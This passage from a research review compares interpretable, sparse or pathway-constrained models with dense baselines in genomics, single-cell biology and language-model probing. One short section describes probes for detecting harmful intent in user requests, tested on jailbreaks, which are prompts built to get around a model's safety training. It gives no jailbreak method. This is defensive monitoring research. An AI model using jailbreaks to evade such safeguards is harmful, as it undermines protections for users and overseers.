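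Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023), in *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, trained all three kinds on inflammatory bowel disease. They had the protein-coding DNA of 3,318 patients and 480 people without the disease. For each of 23,177 genes, they counted a person's variants in 16 categories, and a small network shared by all genes turned the 16 counts into one number. They then compared several ways of combining the genes:

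- **Logistic:** every gene connects directly to the output, so genes can't interact.
- **KEGG:** every gene connects to one pathway unit.
- **Dense:** every gene connects to every unit of a hidden layer.
- **Random:** every gene connects to one randomly chosen unit.

The table gives average AUCs and standard deviations over ten repetitions of threefold cross-validation. The additive model and the random forest are conventional baselines.

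| Model | AUC | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.688 ± 0.006 | |
| KEGG wiring with linear units | 0.717 ± 0.026 | 25,503 |
| Additive model | 0.728 ± 0.006 | 1,734,301 |
| Dense | 0.743 ± 0.009 | 6,515,063 |
| Logistic | 0.753 ± 0.012 | 24,379 |
| KEGG | 0.758 ± 0.007 | 25,503 |
| Random | 0.759 ± 0.008 | 25,503 |
| Random, using 75% of genes | 0.760 ± 0.006 | 19,708 |
| Average of 100 random networks, each using 75% of genes | 0.776 ± 0.003 | 19,709 each |

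Sparsity did not reduce accuracy here. The KEGG network had about 1/255 as many parameters as the dense network and scored 0.015 higher. However, it outperformed the additive model only with at least 80% of the data, or 3,038 people.

Verplaetse and colleagues take the KEGG network's success as evidence that genes interact in this disease, but that evidence looks weak. The logistic network allows no interactions between genes and scored only 0.005 lower, less than one standard deviation. Most of the KEGG network's lead over its linear version therefore probably comes from non-linear processing of variants within each gene.

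Verplaetse and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement of the connections matters by comparing four patterns with equal numbers of connections and hidden units. Random connections did as well as KEGG's, but two methods that learn the pattern from the data did worse: RigL, which repeatedly replaces weak connections during training, and a heavy L1 penalty. They suggest that choosing connections gives the network another way to overfit noisy data.

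The KEGG pattern included pathway information for only about a third of the genes. KEGG lists no pathway for the other 15,219, so Verplaetse and colleagues connected them all to a single dummy unit. Each of the 7,958 genes with listed pathways kept only one, picked at random. Restoring all the listed pathways gave an AUC of 0.756, so the random picks did little harm. The missing annotations may have done more harm, because they put most of the genes in one unit, whereas random wiring would spread them over 281 units, about 82 to each. The result is good evidence that this version of KEGG didn't help, but weaker evidence that a complete map of the pathways wouldn't.

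Averaging 100 randomly wired networks, whose hidden units have no biological meaning, gave the highest score, 0.018 above the single KEGG network. Averaging many KEGG networks might also have raised accuracy, so readable units may not account for the whole difference.

### Random wiring in other networks

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, repeated this kind of test on 15 published models, including P-NET. They randomised the pathway information but kept the number of connections per unit, then ran the original and randomised versions on 20 random splits of each dataset. The table shows P-NET and the models with the largest or statistically significant differences. For models with several randomisations, it gives the range of average scores.

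| Model | Measure | Pathway version | Random version |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| BINN | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937 to 0.958 |
| Pathformer | F1 | 0.609 | 0.587 to 0.614 |
| PathDNN | $R^2$ | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| DeepKEGG | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Concordance index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

The random version did significantly better in the last three models and significantly worse in none. Those three gains are small, and the differences may look more certain than they are because the random splits reuse the same samples. For five of the models, Caranzano and colleagues also tried 30 different randomisations and confirmed that the original one had not performed unusually well by chance.

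Both versions are equally sparse, so this comparison can't show that sparsity improves accuracy, despite the paper's title. A separate test on five of the models varied the share of removed connections from 60% to 99%. The level taken from the pathway databases was never clearly the best, and in BINN and DeepKEGG another level did significantly better. Caranzano and colleagues compared these levels on the test data, which favours whichever level happened to do best there. They recommend tuning sparsity on validation data like any other setting.

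Random wiring may work because the activity of many genes rises and falls together, so a random group of genes can carry much of the same signal as a real pathway. Caranzano and colleagues offer other explanations, including that the databases are missing genes and that a fixed list of pathways can't reflect how pathways change in disease.

The evidence on P-NET itself is mixed. According to Selby and colleagues, *Reusability report* (Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues, 2023) found that performance clearly dropped with random connections, although how the network combined different types of data mattered more. Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the network in *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* and compared it with a random one. P-NET had the highest median AUC, 0.91, but every model tested exceeded 0.85, and the paper describes the sparse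 networks as performing similarly to conventional methods. If the biological wiring helps P-NET, the gain is probably small.

Selby and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on pathway networks and found that weak baselines are common. Only 54 compared the network with one without biological wiring, 56 with a method other than a neural network, and 22 with another pathway network. They conclude that pathway networks perform about as well as denser ones, but that simpler methods such as support vector machines sometimes do better.

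The review also describes ParsVNN, which starts with DrugCell's biological hierarchy and prunes redundant connections. It used up to 90% fewer genes and was significantly more accurate on five datasets. Biological wiring can therefore contain more connections than are needed for accurate prediction. Learned sparsity helped in ParsVNN but not in the bowel-disease study, perhaps because ParsVNN could only remove connections from that hierarchy, which left it fewer ways to overfit.

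Pathway constraints can still reduce accuracy, and they lowered Deep GONet's by about two percentage points. Its test set alone was more than four times the size of P-NET's whole dataset. With more data, there is less overfitting for a constraint to prevent. The loss is consistent with this, although the two networks' tasks also differ.

### How much signal a pathway network needs

*Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (Miller, Roman and colleagues, 2025) tested P-NET on artificial data with a controlled signal. Some genes differed in average value between two classes of samples. Others differed only in their correlations with each other, so a model had to use several genes together.

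With 1,000 samples, stronger correlations rarely improved the predictions. With 10,000 samples and no differences in individual genes, stronger correlations raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.50, the level of guessing, to 0.88. But P-NET relied less on the correlations when individual genes were also informative. In one setting, the share of genes informative only through their correlations that P-NET identified fell from 0.8 to 0.6 as the signal from individual genes grew stronger.

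This may help explain the results with random wiring. P-NET's original dataset has about 1,000 tumours, so the network probably relies mainly on differences in single genes, which it can use no matter which genes share a pathway unit. Miller and colleagues did not include a randomly wired network, which would have tested this directly.

They also added a signal to one gene at a time in real tumour data. P-NET and a random forest both performed best when 5% to 20% of the control samples had a mutation in that gene. At 0.1%, neither detected even strong signals. P-NET generally detected rarer signals than the random forest, but the random forest did better on real inherited variants. Harmful variants were so rare that the average person had fewer than one, and P-NET failed to fit even its training data. Adding the inherited variants to the tumour mutations didn't improve P-NET's predictions,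 but it raised *BRCA2*, a gene with known links to metastatic prostate cancer, from 388th to 78th in importance among 4,854 genes.

The clearest recent claim of a gain in accuracy comes from crop breeding. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, predicted flowering time in 693 lines of maize from about 20,000 DNA variants. They used gene-activity data to select roughly 1,000 genes and to decide which variants to connect to each. The trained network made predictions from DNA alone. When trained on a fifth of the lines, it was more accurate than GBLUP, a standard linear method in plant breeding, in most comparisons.

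GBLUP was not given the gene-activity data, so the network's lead may come from that extra information rather than from its wiring. Comparison with a randomly wired network would have helped to separate the two. The network was more accurate with more genes. Its rank correlation, averaged over four flowering traits, was about 0.65 with roughly 1,000 genes and 0.58 with 50 to 131. It also generalized poorly to genetically distant groups, such as sweet corn, when they were absent from the training data.

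Kontolati and colleagues also simulated the branching of plant shoots, so they knew the true connections between 1,600 genes, four intermediate substances and the outcome. The correctly wired network had a lower error than ridge regression and a dense network when there were fewer training plants than genes. The dense network caught up as the number of plants rose towards 20,000. A constraint that mainly reduces estimation error should produce this pattern. The simulation is a best case for biological wiring, because no real database is complete and free of mistakes.

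### Unstable importance scores

Researchers usually interpret a pathway network by ranking its units by their importance to the prediction. Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy stayed about the same, but many units' importance scores differed from those in the published network. In two layers, the unit ranked first in the published network usually came second. DTox, a network that predicts toxicity, was far less stable, with correlations between the scores of two retrained versions ranging from −0.98 to 0.98.

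The retrained networks predict about equally well but support different explanations, so they form a small Rashomon set. Averaging the scores over many training runs reduces the effect of these differences, but it can't remove a bias that all the runs share.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny looked for such a bias by training P-NET on inputs that all predicted the label perfectly. No gene was more informative than any other, yet some units consistently had much higher scores. The same happened when they shuffled the labels to remove any real relationship with the inputs. Units that many others could reach through the network had higher scores. P-NET adjusts the scores of units with unusually many direct connections, but this does not correct for longer paths.

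To correct for this, they subtract the scores obtained with shuffled labels from the original scores. After this correction, the androgen receptor gene, which is central to prostate cancer, and *MDM4* remained important, while *TP53* fell below zero. The negative score means that the network's wiring alone could account for the high original score of *TP53*. The gene is still relevant, since it is a known driver of the disease.

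Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on four types of cancer. The importance scores of different cancers correlated at 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and at −0.02 to 0.47 afterwards. They interpret the drop as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. Some of the drop may be due to noise, because subtracting one uncertain score from another also lowers correlations.

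Glettig and colleagues partly answer the reliability objection. In their tests, pathway importances were more stable in P-NET than in a randomly wired network, which they attribute to the biological connections. But the scores were also stable when the labels were shuffled, so stability alone can't show that a score reflects biology. For individual genes, random forests and support vector machines gave more stable rankings than any of the neural networks.

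Laboratory experiments provide stronger support. Elmarakeby and colleagues disabled *MDM4*, one of the less expected genes that P-NET ranked highly, in four types of prostate cancer cell, and the number of viable cells fell by about 50% to 80%. This supports the network's ranking of *MDM4* but doesn't test its pathway units. Randomly wired networks can also find relevant genes. Caranzano and colleagues found that 21 of the 100 most important features in DeepKEGG had known links to tumours, compared with 20 of 100 in a randomly wired version.

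A pathway unit may also not measure what its name suggests, because the network is usually trained only to improve the final prediction. In the shoot-branching simulation, Kontolati and colleagues compared each unit with the true amount of the substance it represented. Without any training on those amounts, the units for sucrose, auxin and cytokinins had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 with them, ignoring the sign. The unit for strigolactones reached only 0.15, although its connections were correct. Strigolactones had little effect on the outcome in this simulation, so the network could predict well without representing them. Also training the units on measured amounts raised all four correlations and, when there were few training plants, made the predictions more accurate.

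## Sparse features and simple baselines in single-cell models

Some single-cell models also use pathway masks, usually in the part of the network that reconstructs gene activity. This tends to make reconstruction slightly worse, although knowledge of pathways can help a model combine data from different laboratories. Deep networks have often been no more accurate than simple linear models at predicting how cells respond to a disabled gene, so choosing an interpretable model for this task has meant giving up little accuracy. A model released in December 2026 may be more accurate than the linear models.

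### Counts, batches and perturbations

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. Most counts are zero. A zero may mean the gene is inactive or that the experiment missed its RNA.

Besides identifying cell types (annotation), researchers mostly use these data for two tasks. Integration combines datasets from different laboratories or patients by removing batch effects, the technical differences between experiments. It can fail by leaving cells of the same type separated or by erasing real differences, such as those caused by a disease. In perturbation prediction, a model estimates how the activity of every gene changes after researchers disable or activate a gene, or add a drug.

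### Decoders with readable weights

Many single-cell models are autoencoders that compress a cell's gene activity into a short vector $z$, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) expands its input. As *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* explains, principal component analysis is the special case in which the encoder and decoder are both linear. The popular model scVI uses neural networks for both and represents each cell by a probability distribution over $z$, which makes it a variational autoencoder.

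Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, kept scVI's encoder but replaced its decoder network $f_W$ with a linear function:

$$\mu = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_W(z)\big) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \mu = zW^{\top}$$

Here $\mu$ holds the expected activity of each gene. In the linear version, the weight $w_{gd}$ shows directly how coordinate $d$ affects gene $g$. The test used 125,775 cells from mouse embryos, where only 11% of the counts were non-zero. One coordinate followed the beta-globin genes, which red blood cells need to carry oxygen.

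All the linear versions had a higher reconstruction error than the unrestricted model. Requiring each cell's coordinates to be positive and add up to 1 made them easier to interpret but raised the error further. Svensson and colleagues describe the method as interpretable "without sacrificing much accuracy". As with SAEs, a higher reconstruction error doesn't necessarily worsen predictions such as annotation.

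The non-linear model in *siVAE* outperformed the linear version of scVI, but the two models also assumed different probability distributions for gene activity. The siVAE model performed worse with a count distribution like scVI's, so its non-linear decoder may explain only part of its advantage.

Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity*, went further and assigned each coordinate to a known set of genes. In simplified form, the decoder computes

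$$\hat{x}_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\, w_{ij}\, z_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0$$

where $M_{ij}$ is 1 if gene $i$ belongs to set $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weights can't be negative, so a higher $z_j$ never lowers the reconstructed activity of a gene in its set. Seninge and colleagues tried masking the encoder, the decoder or both, and found that all three designs did slightly worse than the unrestricted autoencoder. They chose to mask only the decoder because that version best separated known cell types and states.

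VEGA also has a side channel of units that connect to every gene. These units considerably improve training, but Seninge and colleagues recommend using no more than 16 so that the named units keep their biological signal. They acknowledge that the restricted decoder predicts less accurately, particularly when simulating how cells would respond to a treatment.

### When known gene programs improve integration

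expiMap has a similar decoder but treats the gene sets as incomplete. Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues (2023), in *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases*, let a gene join a set it isn't listed in, at the cost of an L1 penalty. A second penalty switches off whole sets that add little to the reconstruction.

One integration test involved adding blood cells from eight patients with lupus to an atlas of healthy immune cells. Some of the patients' cells had received interferon-beta, a signalling protein that triggers a strong immune response. Ideally, the untreated cells would mix with healthy cells of the same type while the treated cells stayed apart. For the untreated cells, expiMap had an average batch-correction score of 0.68, compared with 0.47 for scVI, and it also preserved the effect of the treatment.

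Lotfollahi and colleagues then removed the five gene sets that differed most between treated and untreated cells and retrained the model. The retrained model integrated the cells incorrectly, so the gain probably depended on those particular sets. This is stronger evidence for the value of biological knowledge than most pathway-masked networks provide, since many of them do just as well with random connections. But the test was favourable, because interferon signalling is a well-known pathway with its own entries in the Reactome database. In five other tests, each on a different tissue, expiMap was competitive with scVI on an average of nine measures. Lotfollahi and colleagues conclude that the added knowledge makes up for the simpler decoder.

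### Classifying cells from sparse features

In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to scVI and to scGPT, a transformer that represents each cell as 512 numbers. Their main SAE for scGPT explained 99.5% of the variance with 5,000 features, of which 80 could be active in a cell. They trained logistic regressions on the sparse features and on the original activations.

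| Task | Test cells | Sparse features | Original activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cell types | 14,000 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Three phases of cell division | 3,000 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The regressions were trained on 42,000 and 30,000 cells, so estimation error should have been small even for the dense probe. They also needed no pooling, unlike most protein probes, because the SAE encodes one vector per cell. The results are therefore good evidence that the sparse code loses little of the information needed for these two tasks.

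However, neither task is a demanding test. The seven cell types include both "monocyte" and "classical monocyte", which is a kind of monocyte. A classifier that guessed between those two and got everything else right would score 86%, so overlapping labels may limit both probes. The labels for cell division came from the activity of 97 marker genes, but only eight of those genes were in the model's input, so the original activations contained little relevant information for the sparse code to lose.

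Broader cell types can be too easy to classify to make a useful test. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, fitted linear probes to scGPT and Cell2Sentence, a model that represents a cell as a list of gene names. With either model, the probes made at most five errors on test sets of about 9,000 blood or brain cells. If a sparse probe scored as well, that would be little evidence of how well it could make finer distinctions, such as those between the 22 subtypes in their blood dataset.

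A code can also have too many active features to be much of a bottleneck. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) applied an SAE to multiDGD, a model that represents each cell with 20 numbers. On average, 186 features were active per cell, about nine times as many as the numbers they encoded. Schuster also tested SAEs on simulated data with known underlying variables. The SAEs recovered those variables no better than principal component analysis and two other standard linear methods, so there is no general reason to expect sparse features to make predictions more accurate.

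Integration is one task where sparse features might help. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* used SAEs to find both biological and technical signals in scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. Changing selected features reduced unwanted technical effects while preserving the main biological signal. This requires features that separate biological from technical signals, since suppressing a mixed feature would remove both.

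### Many known gene sets, few regulatory targets

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of Geneformer and scGPT, with 32 active features per gene position. Depending on the model and layer, 29% to 59% of the features matched a known gene set or interaction, which is only a rough measure of readability. Removing a feature from Geneformer typically changed the model's predictions for genes in the feature's matching set about 2.4 times as much as its predictions for other genes.

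Kendiukhov then tested whether the features reflect gene regulation, using experiments that suppressed 100 genes in K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells. Forty-eight of the genes code for transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes on or off. Suppressing a gene changed at least one Geneformer feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features matched the factor's known target genes for only three of the 48 transcription factors.

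Training the SAE on more varied tissues raised the number to five, none of which were among the original three. Kendiukhov attributes the low numbers to Geneformer, not to the SAEs, and concludes that the model represents which genes are active together but little about which genes control others. This is plausible, but the SAE could also have lost the information. At the layer tested, the original SAE left 18% of the variance unexplained, and regulatory effects may be small. There were also few chances to find a match, because only 2.5 features changed per suppressed gene on average and the database of known targets is incomplete. Running the same test on the dense activations would help show whether the information was missing from Geneformer or only from the sparse code.

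### Simple baselines for perturbation prediction

Perturbation prediction depends more directly on cause and effect than annotation does, and deep networks have not done well at it. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep models, including scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer, with deliberately simple alternatives.

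The first task was to predict the effect of activating two genes at once. The models could learn from all 100 single-gene experiments and 62 of the pairs, and the other 62 pairs served as the test. The additive baseline uses only the single-gene results:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_{\varnothing}$$

where $y_{\varnothing}$ is the activity in untreated cells, on a logarithmic scale. If activating gene A raises another gene's activity by 1.0 and activating gene B raises it by 0.6, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.6 for the pair. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors.

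The additive baseline is hard to beat because most combined effects are close to additive. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues checked 1,000 genes in each of 124 pairs and detected departures from additivity in about 4% of cases. Biologists often most want to find these interactions, and the additive baseline can't predict any of them. But the deep models were no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

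The second task was to predict the effects of suppressing genes that were absent from the training experiments. Here the linear baseline was

$$Y \approx G\,W P^{\top} + b$$

Each row of $G$ describes a measured gene with ten numbers, and each row of $P$ does the same for a suppressed gene. $W$ links the two, and $b$ is the average outcome of the training experiments. None of the deep models consistently beat this baseline, or even $b$ alone. The best approach was the same linear model with $P$ learned from perturbation experiments in another cell line. Replacing $G$ with the gene descriptions that scGPT or scFoundation had learned from millions of unperturbed cells did not consistently improve on the original linear model.

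These results matter for interpretability because, where a black box is no more accurate than a simple baseline, using an interpretable model need not reduce accuracy. The additive baseline is especially easy to interpret, since each prediction is the sum of two measured effects. The linear baseline is simple but harder to interpret, because its ten numbers per gene are unlabeled. Researchers could test sparse features directly by using a gene's SAE features as its row of $G$ and comparing the result with the dense version.

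Other benchmarks show similar results. In *Systema*, averages of known responses performed comparably to scGPT and two other deep models across ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, found that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result for predicting how a new group of cells responds to a treatment already measured in other groups.

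### Genes that respond to almost anything

Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) suggests that one reason simple baselines do well is that Geneformer's attention predicts the effects of suppressing a gene about as well as correlation does. For each gene suppressed in K562 cells, the study ranked the other genes by how likely their activity was to change. Ranking them by the strength of their connection to the suppressed gene in Geneformer's attention gave an AUC of about 0.70, as did ranking them by the correlation between their activity and that gene's.

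Simpler rankings that ignored which gene had been suppressed did better. Ranking genes by their variance, average activity or share of zero counts gave AUCs of 0.81 to 0.88. The same ranking works for many experiments because some genes change in response to almost any disturbance. A classifier that used all three properties reached 0.895, and adding the attention scores didn't improve it.

The 0.70 comes from Geneformer's attention scores, which leave out information the full model can use, so it does not measure the full model's accuracy. This attempt to interpret the model's internal connections was less useful for prediction than basic facts about each gene.

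Shared responses can also inflate the scores of simple baselines. Suppose that 60% of the variance in a response, measured across genes, is common to all perturbations and the rest is specific to the suppressed gene. A model that predicts only the common part would reach a correlation of $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ with the true response without predicting anything specific to that gene. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that metrics that give high scores to such averages can favour uninformative models, and proposes metrics that focus on the genes whose activity changes.

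The ranking of models can depend on the metric. In a simulated test by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, a model built on scGPT had a larger error across all genes than simply predicting the average response of perturbed cells (0.855 against 0.606). But it identified the perturbation 96% of the time by one measure and captured the main directions of change fairly well. Someone choosing which gene to suppress might reasonably prefer that model.

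An interpretable model can match a black box and still be inaccurate. *VCBench* (2026) tested models on identifying the 50 genes that would change most when researchers perturbed two genes together. Every model's average overlap with the correct list was below 20%, even when both perturbed genes had appeared in training.

### Newer models and the return of a trade-off

A better model could still outperform simple baselines. *The Delta Gap* (2026) found that a simple linear baseline outperformed all the deep models it tested on one large dataset. It also tried predicting each response from the most similar known perturbations. This scored 0.21 when a model chose the matches, but 0.59 when the researchers chose them using the correct answers. The training data therefore contained much more useful information than the model extracted.

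Several developers now report gains. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports that its model significantly outperformed the leading alternatives in every setting tested. The journal version, *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, describes baselines that include deep models, boosted trees and a prediction of no change, but not the average response, which has proved hard to beat. *PerturbDiff* (2026) includes averages and a linear model as baselines. Its errors were comparable to or lower than those of strong baselines on three datasets, though the linear model stayed competitive on average error.

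Google DeepMind's CellGemma, a language model trained on more than 564 million single-cell profiles, has the clearest lead over a simple baseline. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in 32 held-out settings, where the model recovered 49% of the achievable signal. The population average recovered 33%, and the best earlier model that covers a similar range of perturbations recovered 31%. CellGemma closed about a quarter of the gap between the population average and the achievable maximum.

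CellGemma learns how each response differs from the population average, so its training concentrates on what that baseline does not predict. Wang and colleagues also used it to choose compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. In laboratory tests, some of the compounds made the cells easier to attack, although the effects varied between cell lines.

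An interpretable model that only predicts the average would now lose substantial accuracy, but better linear models might lose less. According to *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026), a linear method called COMPASS outperformed GEARS, scGPT and the newer deep model State at predicting responses in unseen cell lines. COMPASS combines a description of each perturbation, shared across cell lines, with a direction specific to each line. Testing COMPASS and CellGemma on the same held-out experiments would show how much of CellGemma's lead a linear model can match.

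## Evidence from language models and images

Researchers have tested sparse features more thoroughly on text than on proteins, RNA or cells. Across 113 text datasets, probes on the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not consistently improve on a good set of ordinary probes, even when labels were scarce. Language models trained to be sparse can predict as well as dense ones, but they need 8 to 1,000 times as much compute, according to the two studies that estimate it. In medical images, a few features retain much, but not all, of the accuracy.

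### Sparse probes on 113 text datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) looked for conditions in which sparse probes would outperform baseline methods. They describe earlier SAE successes as single examples, with baselines of varying rigour. Their 113 tasks are all yes-or-no questions about a text. Many are hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. Most tests used Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, and Gemma Scope, Google's public SAEs for it.

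The sparse probes used only 16 or 128 features from the dictionary. Kantamneni and Engels chose the features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples. The baselines, which used the dense activations, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, a small neural network, boosted trees and a nearest-neighbour method.

The study measures how much a researcher who already has these five methods would gain from sparse probes. For each dataset, Kantamneni and Engels chose the baseline with the highest AUC on validation examples and recorded its AUC on test examples. They then added the sparse probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. The gain from sparse probes is the change in test AUC, which can be negative because a sparse probe may have the highest validation AUC by luck.

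With plenty of balanced data, they expected sparse probes to do worse because an SAE discards information, and this is what they found. They then tried four conditions that make a dense probe harder to fit:

- between 2 and 1,024 examples for training and validation
- positive examples making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data
- wrong labels on up to half of the examples
- test texts from a different domain than the training texts

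Sparse probes gave no advantage in any of these settings, even when data were scarce, where estimation error is large and a sparse code should help most. The baselines probably already achieved most of the possible reduction in that error, because they included methods that reduce it without an SAE, such as penalising large weights or keeping only a few principal components.

### Early gains that disappeared

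In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recount that sparse probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. But they had compared the highest test scores, which favours the method with more attempts. If two probes are equally good and chance moves each one's test AUC by about 0.05, independently of the other, reporting the higher score adds 0.028 on average. When Kantamneni and Engels chose the method on validation data instead, they could not reliably pick the better one.

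Using more of the text also helped sparse probes. The first ones used only the last token (a word or piece of a word). When Kantamneni and Engels took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, the share of comparisons that sparse probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% against a dense probe that used attention pooling, a learned weighted average over all tokens. These percentages would fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, so the differences may depend on very few datasets.

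The protein studies could use the same control, because their dense probes mostly average activations over positions with equal weights. Using attention pooling in those probes might remove some of the small lead that sparse features had on mutational scans.

Sparse features also revealed faults in the datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, for example, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers could find the same faults with ordinary logistic regression by examining which tokens it responded to, but Kantamneni and Engels found the SAE features considerably easier to use, partly because public tools for browsing them already exist.

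A commenter on their post argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse than a dense probe in this test, because the study used the same layer for every task and the model may not represent a given concept with a few features at that layer. A probe limited to 16 features can't combine many weakly related directions the way a dense probe can. Another commenter accepted the point in principle but doubted that trying more layers would change much. Probes in most of the protein studies used the whole dictionary, so some of the loss on text may come from choosing so few features rather than from the SAE.

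### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025, after training probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. According to notes on the project, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, they expected a probe on a few readable features to depend less on accidental patterns in the training data. They tested this on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

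The SAE probes did worse than linear probes on the dense activations. Those linear probes were nearly perfect, so the SAE probes had almost no room to do better. Still, the loss appeared under changed conditions, where readable features were supposed to help. Koh and colleagues' concept model did have an advantage on birds with unfamiliar backgrounds, but people had chosen its concepts, and none of them described the background. An SAE, by contrast, learns whatever helps to reconstruct the activations, which can include accidental patterns.

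Smith and colleagues deprioritized fundamental SAE research because of this and parallel work. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the researcher agarriga calls the wider turn against SAEs an overcorrection.

Later evidence suggests that current SAEs often miss the features they are meant to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. According to *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026), the same study replaced learned feature directions or activation patterns with noise, and these random versions matched fully trained SAEs on sparse probing. The protein studies lack such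 a control, so random versions may match their small gains too.

### One direction with most of the variance

The massive activations described earlier are very large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. They can be nearly the same regardless of the text, and they cause the model's attention to concentrate on their positions. They also make an SAE's reconstruction look better than it is. Delisle and Tan also show that these activations distort the sparse code.

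An SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. TopK training doesn't favor any one solution, so each run finds a different set of features. In the ten models tested, 38 to 106 features, about 1% of those in use, helped reconstruct this direction. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in three of the models pointed at least slightly along the dominant direction, which left little capacity for anything else.

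Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the damage from inserting the SAE into a model by up to 44%, but it hardly affected probes. Delisle and Tan fitted logistic regressions to four tasks covering the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topic of news stories and the emotion in short messages. The table gives the average accuracy of probes on standard SAE features and on dense activations, with the features and activations each averaged over up to 64 tokens.

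| Language model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | Dense activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| Average of all eight models | 58.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 84.3% |

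Probes limited to 20 features lose about six points on average, and those limited to 100 lose a little over two, so much of the loss comes from the limit on the number of features. The dense probe's estimation error should also be fairly small, since there are up to 2,000 training examples per class.

The dominant direction alone scored 38% to 40%, compared with about 35% for guessing. It accounts for most of the variance but contains almost no information about these labels. Removing it from the dense activations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Training the SAE without it changed average accuracy with 20 features by less than one point in every model.

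Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain why sparse probes did badly in Kantamneni and Engels's study. They also have little effect on Gemma Scope. Excluding the dominant direction typically raises the share of variance it leaves unexplained by only a few per cent.

### Adding the error back

The correction by Delisle and Tan sends one number per token around the sparse code. Researchers who trace a model's computations through SAE features often go further and add back the whole reconstruction error as an "error node":

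$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{x} + e = x$$

The later layers then receive the original activations, so the model's predictions don't change. But this doesn't show how much accuracy the sparse code preserves, because the error node has as many dimensions as the original vector and can carry whatever the code misses. Delisle and Tan cite evidence from Engels and colleagues that a linear function of the activations can predict much of this error. The error therefore has some structure, and it may contain information that a probe could use.

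### Training with few connections

Researchers can avoid reconstruction error by training a language model that is sparse from the start. How its predictive accuracy compares with a dense model's depends on whether the two have the same total size, number of active parts or compute.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. This resembles a pathway mask, except that training, rather than a database, determines the connections.

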